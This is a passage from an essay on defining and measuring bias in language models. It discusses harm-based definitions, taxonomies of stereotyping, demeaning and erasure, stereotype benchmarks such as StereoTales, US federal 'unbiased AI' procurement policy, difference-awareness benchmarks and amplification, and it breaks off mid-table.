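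Naming the harm also changes what a tester has to measure. If the engineering firm worries that qualified women lose jobs, it must count the qualified women whom its assistant turns away. If it worries that managers will think less of women engineers, it must read the assistant's comments about applicants and find out how managers take them. The gap between John's 58 points and Mary's 56 does not measure either harm. Suppose the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 50, and no manager sees the scores. John and Mary both get interviews. The assistant is still biased if bias means a changed answer, but someone who defines bias as harm has to point to a person whom the gap hurts, such as a woman who scores 49 under her own name and would have scored 51 under a man's.

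### What researchers left unsaid

Blodgett and colleagues sorted 146 papers on bias in language systems by the problem that each paper's researchers said motivated their work and by the problem that their techniques measured or reduced. A paper could count in several rows, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks.

| Problem | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers with a technique for it |
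|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Thirty papers cited lost jobs, loans and similar losses as a reason to study bias, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent ethical concern in about a third of the papers they reviewed. Those papers often treated bias as a source of errors, such as worse translations of sentences about women.

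The 2020 survey "Language (Technology) is Power" made three recommendations. First, researchers should draw on work outside their field about how language helps keep some groups above others, and should treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, even when they don't lead to something like a lost job. Second, researchers should state explicitly why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, and what values underlie that judgment. Third, they should study how people actually use language by working with the communities a system affects, and should question why technologists hold the power to decide what gets built, including whether to build a system at all.

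The case of African American English shows what the recommendations add. On the group-results view, a toxicity classifier is biased because it flags harmless posts in the dialect more often than other harmless posts. Blodgett and colleagues ask how those flags affect people. A platform may remove the posts, which makes it harder for speakers to take part, or speakers may have to change how they write. The flags also reinforce an old belief that the dialect is bad English. That belief already harms the dialect's speakers at school, in the search for housing and in court, where people misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. Equalising the false positive rate would help with some of this, but it wouldn't change who decides which speakers matter. Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on English dialects for the voice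 assistant Siri. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market.

Five years later, researchers had mostly not taken up the second recommendation. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from a decade of leading conferences and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 gave examples and the other 94 gave only mathematics. A formula can be precise and still not define bias. For example, Ghate, Choudhry and Bannihatti Kumar measure gender bias in image search by the difference between the number of men and the number of women in the results. The formula gives zero when the numbers match, but it doesn't explain why a search for "nurse" ought to return as many men as women, or who is harmed when it doesn't.

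The review also found that 151 papers (79.9%) studied gender, and 138 of those treated it as binary. Race or ethnicity appeared in 57 papers, age in 39, religion in 36 and nationality in 25, while only a few covered caste or people who stutter. Researchers often explained that labelled data on men and women were easy to find. Blodgett and colleagues had warned against measuring "only what is convenient to measure", and convenience seems to have strongly influenced which groups researchers study.

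Ghosh and Wilson use the word "bias" more broadly than most people in this debate, to mean any slant, good or bad, and they treat harm as a separate matter. They imagine a model that favours some ages over others by offering flu shots first to older adults and young children, because those groups are at greater risk. Friedman and Nissenbaum would say that this model isn't biased. The disagreement is mostly about words, because under either definition a researcher who finds a difference between groups still has to argue that it harms someone.

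### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing

Representational harm is harder to identify than a lost job because it may not involve a loss that a tester can count. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* gives two examples from research on search engines. A search for "doctor" returned more pictures of men than of women, and a search for "Black girls" returned pornographic sites while one for "white girls" did not. Such results can change what people believe about a group, and therefore its standing in society.

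Researchers have drawn up several lists of representational harms, but these tend to mix a system's behavior with its later effects. Blodgett's 2021 list, for example, includes both stereotyping and the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate. A tester can find a stereotype by reading a chatbot's reply, but would have to follow people over time to find out whether they had withdrawn from public debate.

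*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin to separate biased language from the harm it causes. Austin distinguished the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs by saying them, and the effects that follow. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but the act is a request, and the intended effect is that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and define the harm as their effect of entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Because a chatbot has no intentions, they define the act by how a human reader would understand the text.

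They illustrate the three acts with sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic statements:

- **Stereotyping** presents a group's members as alike and as different from other people, and makes some trait a mark of truly belonging to the group. "Gay men are not very masculine" does this, because it implies that a masculine gay man is not a proper example of one.
- **Demeaning** lowers a group by setting it apart, but doesn't make the trait a test of membership. The example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
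- **Erasing** denies or blurs differences that matter to people, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

Each act divides into narrower patterns, some of which sound friendly. Flattering stereotypes still count as stereotyping, and a reply that calls disabled engineers "so brave in the face of so much adversity" counts as demeaning because it reduces them to one admired quality. An insult to a football team's fans can have the same form, but Corvi and colleagues don't count it as a fairness-related harm, because people mostly choose their team and fans have no history of exclusion from jobs or power.

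The scheme lets a tester label a reply from the text alone because Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, whether or not it persuades anyone. This assumes by definition an effect that it would be better to measure. A single sentence that no one believes or reads has probably not strengthened any hierarchy. Chien and Danks, whose 2024 account Corvi and colleagues discuss, place the harm in people's minds, for example in the stress of feeling threatened or in how people come to see their own identity. That is closer to what most people mean by harm, but measuring it requires studies of people, such as experiments on readers' beliefs. Until someone has done those studies, it seems safer to treat the acts as likely causes of harm than as harm already done.

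A scheme that labels single sentences can also miss a pattern across many of them. If a chatbot writes a hundred stories about engineers and makes 95 of them men, there may be no stereotyping sentence in any of the stories. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework looks at individual outputs and would need adapting to cover distributions.

### The six components of erasure

Erasure is the hardest of the three acts to spot, because the evidence is often an omission, and every text omits things. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) list what a tester has to specify before counting an omission as erasure. They work through an example in which the summary of a news article about a police shooting ends, "He then died in an officer-involved shooting."

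| Component | What the tester specifies | In the news summary |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the text erases | The officers' role in the man's death |
| Object of analysis | Where the tester looks | The summary that the system wrote |
| Background conditions | A social or historical pattern that the system ought not to repeat | News media playing down the police's use of deadly force |
| Base knowledge | The information that the output should reflect | The contents of the original article |
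| Alternative | A better output, which repeats the pattern less | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the output gives the target less weight than the alternative does | Wording that hides who fired |

Erasure occurs when the object of analysis emphasizes the target less than would an alternative that reflects the same base knowledge but does less to repeat the background conditions.

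Each component excludes some cases. If the article never said who fired, the system had nothing to erase, because a summary should contain only what its source contains. If the summary had left out the weather, the tester could still write a fuller alternative, but no unjust pattern would make the omission matter. The target may also differ from the victims. Here the vague wording shields the police and wrongs the people they shoot, along with those people's communities. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that histories that leave out the colonial powers harm Indigenous peoples.

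The definition also applies to other uses. Suppose Mary's CV says that she led the redesign of a bridge, and the firm's assistant summarises this as "worked on a bridge redesign". The target is her leadership, the base knowledge is her CV, and the alternative is a summary that keeps the word "led". Calling this erasure also requires a background condition, such as a habit of crediting women's engineering work to their colleagues. If the assistant shortens John's CV in the same way, the complaint about Mary's summary is weaker, but it remains under this definition because cutting the same word may do more damage to people whose leadership others already doubt.

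Liu and colleagues then used the six components to examine nine earlier papers on erasure, and found that the researchers had rarely spelled out a better alternative. Schwöbel and colleagues (2023), for instance, compared the probability that a model completes "I am from" with a given country to that country's share of the world's English speakers. They counted a country as erased if its probability was too low. But they could have used each country's share of the model's users instead. It isn't clear why either share is the right one, and choosing one means judging how much attention a country deserves.

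The definition isn't enough to settle such a choice. A police spokesman might reject the alternative in the table because he thinks neutral wording is right until an inquiry has finished. He and the tester would at least know that they disagree about the background conditions, not the summary's content.

### Harmful associations in 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) looked for patterns that can't be seen in a single reply by asking 23 models for short stories in ten languages. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 99.7% on a standard question-answering test of bias. Each prompt fixed a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as their religion, income level or line of work. The model chose everything else. With 36 situations and 79 possible facts, each model wrote 2,844 stories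 per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages.

Three smaller language models then read each story and recorded up to 19 attributes of the character, including age, gender, education and housing. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, these readings contradicted theirs 4.8% of the time. To see which attributes went together, they computed a figure called lift:

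$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(B=b\mid A=a)}{P(B=b)}$$

Here $a$ is the fact the prompt fixed and $b$ is a fact the model supplied. Suppose 4% of all characters are Jewish, but 10% of the characters the prompt puts in finance are Jewish. The lift is 10/4, or 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the pairs with a lift of at least 2 that were unlikely to be due to chance, which left 1,580 different associations.

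A group of 247 people recruited in the UK judged which of these associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 associations, so about eight people rated each one. Without seeing the stories, they read a statement of the pattern, for example that Jewish characters work in finance more often than others do, and marked on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype. A separate question asked whether the pattern is common in real life. An association counted as harmful if its median rating for harm was 4 ("agree") or higher.

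All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones each. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often. Twelve models made characters in business, finance and law disproportionately Jewish, and nine gave Jewish characters those jobs disproportionately often. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but telling them to make characters diverse and inclusive made little difference.

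The harmful associations a model produced often depended on the language of the prompt. About half appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. Some associations, such as the one between administrative jobs and women, appeared in every language. A developer who tests only in English would therefore miss many of the stereotypes that users of other languages see.

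These results are good evidence that current models share stereotypes that direct questions don't reveal. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them, because the prompts asked for stories with a lot of detail about the character's background. A model that has to mention religion, income and schooling in 200 words has more chances to use a stereotype than one writing a bedtime story.

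The word "harmful" also covers very different associations here. For 26 of the 50 associations rated most harmful, most raters also thought the pattern was common in real life. All 23 models linked low income with little education, and poor health with disability. Both links count as harmful, as does the link between Jews and finance. This is consistent with defining bias as harm, since an accurate generalisation can still hurt people. But a total that includes both an antisemitic stereotype and a fact about poverty is hard to interpret, and a ranking of models by that total is even harder to interpret.

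### Whose judgment of harm?

Critics of the harm view say that people disagree too much about harm for it to serve as a definition. Stereotypes also vary from place to place, so *SHADES*, a 2025 dataset, gathers them from 20 regions and in 16 languages. In StereoTales, about 90% of the raters were white, and all of them lived in one country. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel on purpose, arguing that a worldwide one would have produced polarised ratings and a less consistent standard. That is a reasonable way to get stable ratings, but it leaves out the disagreement the critics describe. It is also hard to reconcile with the third recommendation of Blodgett and colleagues, since few of the raters belonged to the ethnic minorities that many of the associations concern.

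Le Jeune and colleagues describe their counts as conservative, because British raters may not recognise a stereotype that hurts people elsewhere. The panel may also have overrated some harms. It rated a link between living in a city and having no children as more harmful, at 4.29 on average, than a link between Jewish characters and finance, at 3.86. With seven or eight people rating each association, one or two changed answers can change whether it counts as harmful.

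Another objection is that judgments of harm are slow and expensive to collect. But in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose jobs include testing language systems for such harms, and found that problems of scale seldom stopped them from using a published test. All 12 had rejected tests that didn't fit their own system. Several said that harms depend on cultural context, and some said that disagreements about harm made it hard to tell whether a test was any good. The sample was small and probably leaned towards people with complaints, so it can't show how common these problems are.

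Developers can also ask language models to judge harm, which is cheap. In StereoTales, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the human ratings. Compared with the British panel, models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful, and those about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. A developer who relies on a model's ratings would therefore underestimate the harm of stereotypes about education and income, which were among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the models' own stories.

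People who hold the harm view accept that judgments of harm differ, but reply that every other measure of bias also contains such a judgment, which its users seldom state. StereoSet's ideal score of 50 is based on the judgment that a good model prefers a stereotype exactly as often as its opposite. A tester who requires only equal true positive rates has chosen to consider the qualified people a system rejects and ignore the unqualified people it accepts. One practitioner whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed described what happens when nobody has made the judgment in advance: "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

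Choosing a statistic still involves a value judgment, but statistics give more consistent results than panel ratings of harm. Two testers with opposite politics will compute the same true positive rate from the same records and labels, while two panels may rate the same association differently. An engineering firm can get some of this consistency and still address harm if it first writes down which harm it wants to prevent and whom it would affect, then picks a statistic that tracks that harm.

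People with different ideas of fairness will still disagree after a harm is written down, and some writers doubt that any neutral standard exists. For example, Corvi and colleagues class the claim that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" as a form of erasure because it ignores differences in what people need, but many people would call the same claim a principle of fairness.

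## Should a fair model treat every group alike?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 100 short stories about engineers, in a country where 15% of engineers are women. How many of the engineers in the stories should be women? People give different answers because they hold the model to different standards.

Suppose a model describes 100 engineers, and 15% of real engineers are women. Some people consider a model fair if it ignores group membership. Such a model has no reason to prefer men or women, so they would expect about 50 of each. Others want outputs to match actual statistics. They would expect 15 women and would call 50 a distortion, even if well intended. A third group wants outputs to reflect a juster world. They argue that the 15% is partly a product of past discrimination and that copying it helps to preserve it. They would aim for the share that a fairer society would have, which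 might not be 50%. Still others believe that no neutral standard exists. In their view, any choice of number expresses an attitude to women and engineering, and the developer should state which attitude it chose.

Treating groups identically and trying to make the world more just lead to similar stories here, but the two aims conflict in hiring. If John and Mary send the engineering firm equally good CVs, identical treatment requires equal scores. Someone who wants to make up for the firm's past neglect of women might give Mary a higher score.

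### The case for ignoring group membership

Defenders of identical treatment argue that people should be judged as individuals. An engineer doesn't choose her gender, and it doesn't affect how well she designs bridges, so an employer who considers it is judging her by something other than her work. Defenders add that governments and employers have often used racial and gender categories to exclude people. If developers may treat groups differently for good reasons, someone has to decide which reasons are good, and that person may be prejudiced. A rule without exceptions avoids this risk and is easy to check with a counterfactual test.

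US law contains much of the same idea. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions policies that took applicants' race into account. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Legal scholars call this the anticlassification view, which holds that sorting people by race is itself wrong. The rival antisubordination view holds that the wrong is keeping a group in an inferior position, so a policy that considers race to end that position may be fair.

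In February 2024, this old argument became a political dispute about AI after users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and received some that showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, explaining that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

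*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideology to keep out, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

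The White House's complaints draw on two standards, factual accuracy and identical treatment. One complaint is that a model depicted a Viking as the wrong race, which is historically inaccurate. Another is that a model refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which is unequal treatment. These standards can conflict. For example, a truthful answer about the US military draft has to distinguish between men and women, because the draft applies only to men. The order also counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, so it is unclear how a model should answer a factual question about, say, the field experiment in which employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names.

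The order is still in force, although officials have softened some of the contract language that implements it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's memo of 11 December 2025, required agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and it lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise. Agencies may ask vendors for evidence that includes bias tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, which apply counterfactual testing to political views.

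The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then rewrote its own contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. The clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors towards accuracy and objectivity, but lets the government test a model for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". A Pentagon memo dated the next day, described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), restated that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and included template contract wording for military buyers.

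Critics object to the order's aims and its vagueness. The Brennan Center (2025) argued that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, and Hickok (2026) argued that the budget office's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. In an interview for Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but said she didn't know exactly what unsolicited ideological content means. This vagueness weakens the order even by its supporters' standards. Identical treatment appealed to them partly because nobody had to be trusted to make exceptions, but officials now have to decide which content is ideological.

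### When ignoring groups gives a wrong answer

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) begin with the same Gemini pictures as the White House, but they blame the habit of treating every distinction between groups as unfair. In two of their other examples, Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini recommended casting Benedict Cumberbatch as the last emperor of China. They argue that these models lack difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups where the facts or a stated value call for it.

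One review of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring groups altogether. The review also sorted the benchmarks by the kind of answer their questions require.

| Kind of test | Rewards ignoring groups | Requires noticing a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 7 | 0 |
| Normative | 6 | 3 |
| Correlation | 19 | 4 |

The counts include separate parts of some benchmarks, and the table leaves out one descriptive test that Wang and colleagues couldn't classify.

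Descriptive tests use questions about the world as it is. One example is whether a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse the cap but generally not the hijab, and a model that treats the two alike is wrong about the law.

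Normative tests measure a model against a view of how the world ought to be, so their correct answers depend on a value that the tester should state. DiscrimEval, Anthropic's set of yes-or-no decisions, is based on the value that people who differ only in age, gender or race should get the same answer. Most people would accept that for loans. But DiscrimEval also includes a question about whether to go on a date with someone, and few people would call it unfair to prefer one gender when dating.

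Correlation tests look for an association without specifying whether the model should describe the world accurately or meet an ideal. A tester might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". If "nurse" appears more often for women, the model may have described the workforce correctly or fallen short of an ideal, and the prompt doesn't establish which standard applies. The question about the 100 engineers is also a correlation test. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to grade.

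They therefore wrote four descriptive and four normative benchmarks of their own. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer singles out one group and 1,000 where it treats both groups alike. The model always chooses between two groups and a "no difference" option. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Right answer | Model picks first group | Model picks second group | Model treats them alike |
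|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A = 600 | B = 100 | C = 300 |
| No difference | D = 150 | E = 50 | F = 800 |

A counts the questions where the model correctly picked out a group. B counts those where it picked the wrong group, and C those where it missed the difference. D and E count the questions where it made a distinction that it shouldn't have, and F those where it rightly made none. (The "first group" in the top row is just whichever group is correct, since the real options vary in order.) The first measure is

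$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}$$

which here is 600/1,000, or 0.60. It is the share of real differences that the model got right. The second is

$$\text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

which is 600/800, or 0.75. It falls when the model distinguishes between groups without reason. Both measures are needed, because a model could get a perfect DiffAware of 1 and still make a false distinction in all 1,000 of the other questions. Its CtxtAware would then be only 0.50. Random guessing scores one third on both.

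DiffAware penalizes B and C equally, although they are opposite failures. If B were 300 and C were 100, the score would still be 0.60, but the model's main problem would be picking the wrong group. This could happen on the descriptive questions, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010. A model may get that wrong simply because it lacks the information.

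Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b looked the fairest on the older tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1 on DiscrimEval and BBQ, a question-answering test of stereotypes. On the new benchmarks they seldom scored above 0.75. Models with better general knowledge and reasoning had higher CtxtAware scores, but DiffAware scores showed no such trend, which suggests that more capable models won't automatically get better at recognising differences.

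Four debiasing prompts from earlier work, such as an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, lowered DiffAware scores on nearly every benchmark when tested on three of the larger models. Scores dropped most on the normative benchmarks. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could argue for asylum. In the clearest failures, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed its answer to "neither" once the prompt told it to be fair.

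That last result is hard to defend under any of the four standards, because the model no longer gave the correct answer to a factual question. The normative results are more open to dispute. In one benchmark, the model is asked whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black or white Americans in a given occupation. If Black Americans are underrepresented in it, a model that answers "no additional effort" loses a point, although a supporter of identical treatment would give the same answer. A low score may therefore reflect a different view of affirmative action rather than a lack of awareness. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree with some of their values. They advise testers to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average across them.

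### Noticing a difference and acting on it

In an October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They compare this to what psychologists call heuristic substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one.

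The test of this idea has two steps. First, the model is given two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: everyone should have equal basic liberties, and inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged. It has to label the question "liberty" if group membership shouldn't matter, or "difference" if it should. Then it answers the question.

The researchers tested this two-stage prompt with ten models on Wang and colleagues' four normative benchmarks. They compared it with asking the model directly, asking it to reconsider, giving it the two principles without the extra step, and showing it two solved examples from the same benchmark. The two-stage prompt had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On the affirmative-action questions, it raised the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 from 12% to 79%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna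 from 77% to 90%.

However, DiffAware covers only questions where the groups should be treated differently, and the gains came with worse performance on the other half of the benchmark, where they should be treated alike. Eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of the affirmative-action questions "difference", although only half should have had that label. The same eight got between 49% and 55% of all the answers right, while a model that always replied "no additional effort" would get 50%. Calculations from the published scores show that GPT-5.6 Luna correctly treated the groups alike in about 440 of 1,000 cases when asked directly, but in only about 140 with the two-stage prompt. Its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the shortcut has moved from the decision to the labelling step.

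Results were better on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, where GLM-5.1's overall accuracy rose from 56% to 82%. But it still got 77% right when the researchers replaced its labels with the opposite ones, and it averaged 74% with prompts that only made it answer a second time. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the model first working out whether the groups differed.

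Zhang and colleagues also examined the neurons in the seven models they could run on their own hardware. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the correct label inserted and once with the opposite label, and recorded which neurons responded most differently. This identified one set of neurons linked to "difference" and another linked to equal treatment. They then switched off (ablated) the 100 neurons in each layer most closely linked to the correct label and reran the affirmative-action questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points where the groups should be treated differently and by 20.4 points where they should be treated alike. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

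When the researchers inserted no label, the equal-treatment neurons were the more active set on over 70% of the questions in six of the seven models, which fits the claim that equal treatment is the default. The ablation results show that both sets of neurons affect the answers, since ablating random neurons had little effect. But the researchers found these neurons by inserting a label, and they measured the damage from ablation after giving the models the correct label. The neurons may carry the instruction to treat groups alike or differently without determining which treatment a question calls for.

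The study gives good evidence that a prompt can shift a model between ignoring groups and considering them, and weaker evidence that models can already identify which is appropriate. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when their prompts for more difference awareness raised DiffAware and lowered CtxtAware. Neither "ignore groups" nor "consider groups" therefore works as a general instruction. The firm could tell its assistant to ignore gender when scoring CVs and to consider religion when answering questions about dress codes, but someone would have to specify those cases.

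### When an association matches the statistics

People who judge a model against real-world statistics doubt that an accurate association can be a bias. Word vectors that place "nurse" nearer to women than to men closely track US employment figures, so by this standard they are not biased. But a model that has learned the right rate can still exaggerate it.

Suppose a model gives an engineer the pronoun "he" with a probability of 0.85 and "she" with a probability of 0.15, exactly the real shares. Many applications lower the temperature setting, which makes less likely words rarer still. At temperature $T$, the probability $p$ of "he" becomes

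$$p'=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, so 100 stories will contain about 15 women. At 0.5, $p'$ is 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, so the stories will contain about three women. At zero, the program always picks the more likely word, so they will contain none. Researchers call this exaggeration amplification. Even someone who wanted the outputs to match the real world would count it as a failure.

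Researchers have found amplification in several systems. *Men Also Like Shopping*, a 2017 paper by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, examined systems that label images. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but the trained system labeled the cook as a woman in about 84% of cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues' biography classifier would also have reduced women's share of surgeons.

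But models don't always amplify real-world skews. In 2021, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues compared the jobs that GPT-2 gave to men and women with US labour statistics. For most occupations the model's skew resembled the real one, and where they differed, the model tended to be closer to an even split. GPT-2 is an old model without alignment training, so current chatbots may behave differently. StereoTales doesn't show whether they amplify real skews, because its lift figures compare the models' characters with one another and not with any real population.

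An accurate statistic about a group can also be the wrong one to use. Suppose 850 men and 150 women apply to the engineering firm, and 60% of each group are qualified. That makes 510 qualified men and 90 qualified women, so 85% of the qualified applicants are men. An association between "engineer" and men would be accurate for this pool. Yet Mary is as likely to be qualified as John, and an assistant that marked her down because most engineers are men would be making a mistake in probability by confusing the share of engineers who are women with the chance that a woman is a good engineer.

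The case is harder when qualification rates do differ, say 60% for men and 40% for women. Gender then carries some information about who is qualified before anyone reads the CVs, and a purely statistical standard would permit the assistant to use it. Reading the CVs would make most of that information redundant, but perhaps not all of it.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a judgment and whether to call it a stereotype. Lawrence Blum argued in 2004 that stereotypes are false or misleading generalisations, held in a way that makes them resistant to evidence. On his account, an accurate generalisation held with an open mind isn't a stereotype. Erin Beeghly defended a broader, descriptive account in 2015, on which people can stereotype without error, and whether they do wrong is a separate question. Her account better fits how researchers use the word for language models, since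 tests such as StereoSet don't measure whether an association is true.

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip badly because the available evidence supports that expectation. Basu argues that the belief itself can wrong the diner, partly because racism has shaped the world that the evidence comes from. Philosophers who think that only evidence should determine belief reply that the wrong must lie elsewhere, such as in how the waiter then treats the diner.

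This dispute matters less for language models than for people, because we can judge what a model does with an association without deciding whether the model holds beliefs. If a student asks what percentage of engineers are women, the accurate answer is also the fair one. If the firm's assistant uses the same figure to lower Mary's score, it fails the test that Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed, because the figure's accuracy doesn't make it appropriate grounds for rejecting her. For people who define bias by unfair treatment, an association that matches the statistics is therefore not a bias in itself. Those who define bias as stereotyped association inside the model will still want to record it, since it could affect a later decision.

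### Giving up on a neutral standard

None of this determines how many of the 100 fictional engineers should be women. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this question has no neutral answer in open-ended writing, because bias always means deviation from some standard. A law or a benchmark can supply an external standard for a system that makes decisions, but a story or a conversation has none. Readers also often value writing because it has its own voice.

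Murray-Rust and colleagues propose replacing the term "bias" with "positionality", which comes from feminist philosophy. It means that people always see and speak from a particular position in society, and that being open about that position makes their claims easier to judge. Some social scientists publish positionality statements, which explain how they relate to the people they study. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow the term because users treat a model's output as if someone were speaking, and often trust it more than they should, though they don't claim that a model is a person with a life story.

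On this account, a model's position builds up in layers. Web text comes first, followed by the developer's choices about what to filter out, the preferences of the people who rate responses, the hidden instructions a company adds for its product, and finally the conversation with the user. The account distinguishes, at each layer, between who made the choices, what those people intended and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African American English. Someone who asked only whether the finished model is biased could easily miss that step.

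Murray-Rust and colleagues persuasively criticize vendors who present a model as having no position. Any proposed number of women engineers in a model's output rests on a choice, and a developer who calls that choice neutral makes it harder for anyone to object. But they go too far when they write that open-ended language offers "no counterfactual output" to test. GAMA-Bench measured a difference in blame between free-form replies to men and to women, though there is no agreed view of how large such a difference should be.

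Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that a focus on bias is practical because people can formalise bias and test for it. Their own proposal, to ask "Where is this spoken from?", gives up much of that advantage. The question has no passing score, so a regulator couldn't set a limit and a developer couldn't tell whether a new version was better than the last. It would also help Mary very little. If the assistant rejects her because she is a woman, she needs a rule that the firm has broken, and a candid description of the assistant's outlook doesn't give her one. They would probably agree about hiring, since they limit their argument to cases where no law or benchmark applies. But a firm can use one model both to sort CVs and to write the comments that managers read, so the boundary isn't always clear.

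A public statement of position could restore part of what the proposal gives up. If a developer declares that half the engineers in its model's stories will be women, a tester can count them and report any shortfall. The White House order already allows something similar, since vendors may meet its neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions, specifications or test results. Hickok's complaint about vendors who evaluate themselves applies to both arrangements, so outsiders would need enough access to do the counting. Even then, they could only show whether a developer had kept to its declared position. A developer that openly chose to have every engineer written as a man, and did so consistently, would pass, and critics would have to argue that the position itself is unfair to women.

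## Do biased representations lead to biased outputs?

Whichever standard a developer chooses for its model's outputs, it still has to find out what causes the unfair ones. If biased representations cause biased outputs, the developer could measure and correct the representations once, before anyone builds a product on the model. Much of the case for intrinsic measures depends on this hope.

The hope combines two claims. One is that a model's intrinsic score predicts how biased its outputs will be. The other is that changing the representations will change the outputs. Either can be true without the other, as the invented formula for the CV assistant shows. In $S = 10E + bN - cG$, $N$ is how close the applicant's first name is to "engineer" in the model's vectors, and $b$ is how much that closeness counts. Suppose three assistants differ in both:

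| Assistant | Men's lead in N | b | Men's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 30 | 3 points |
| Second | 0.2 | 10 | 2 points |
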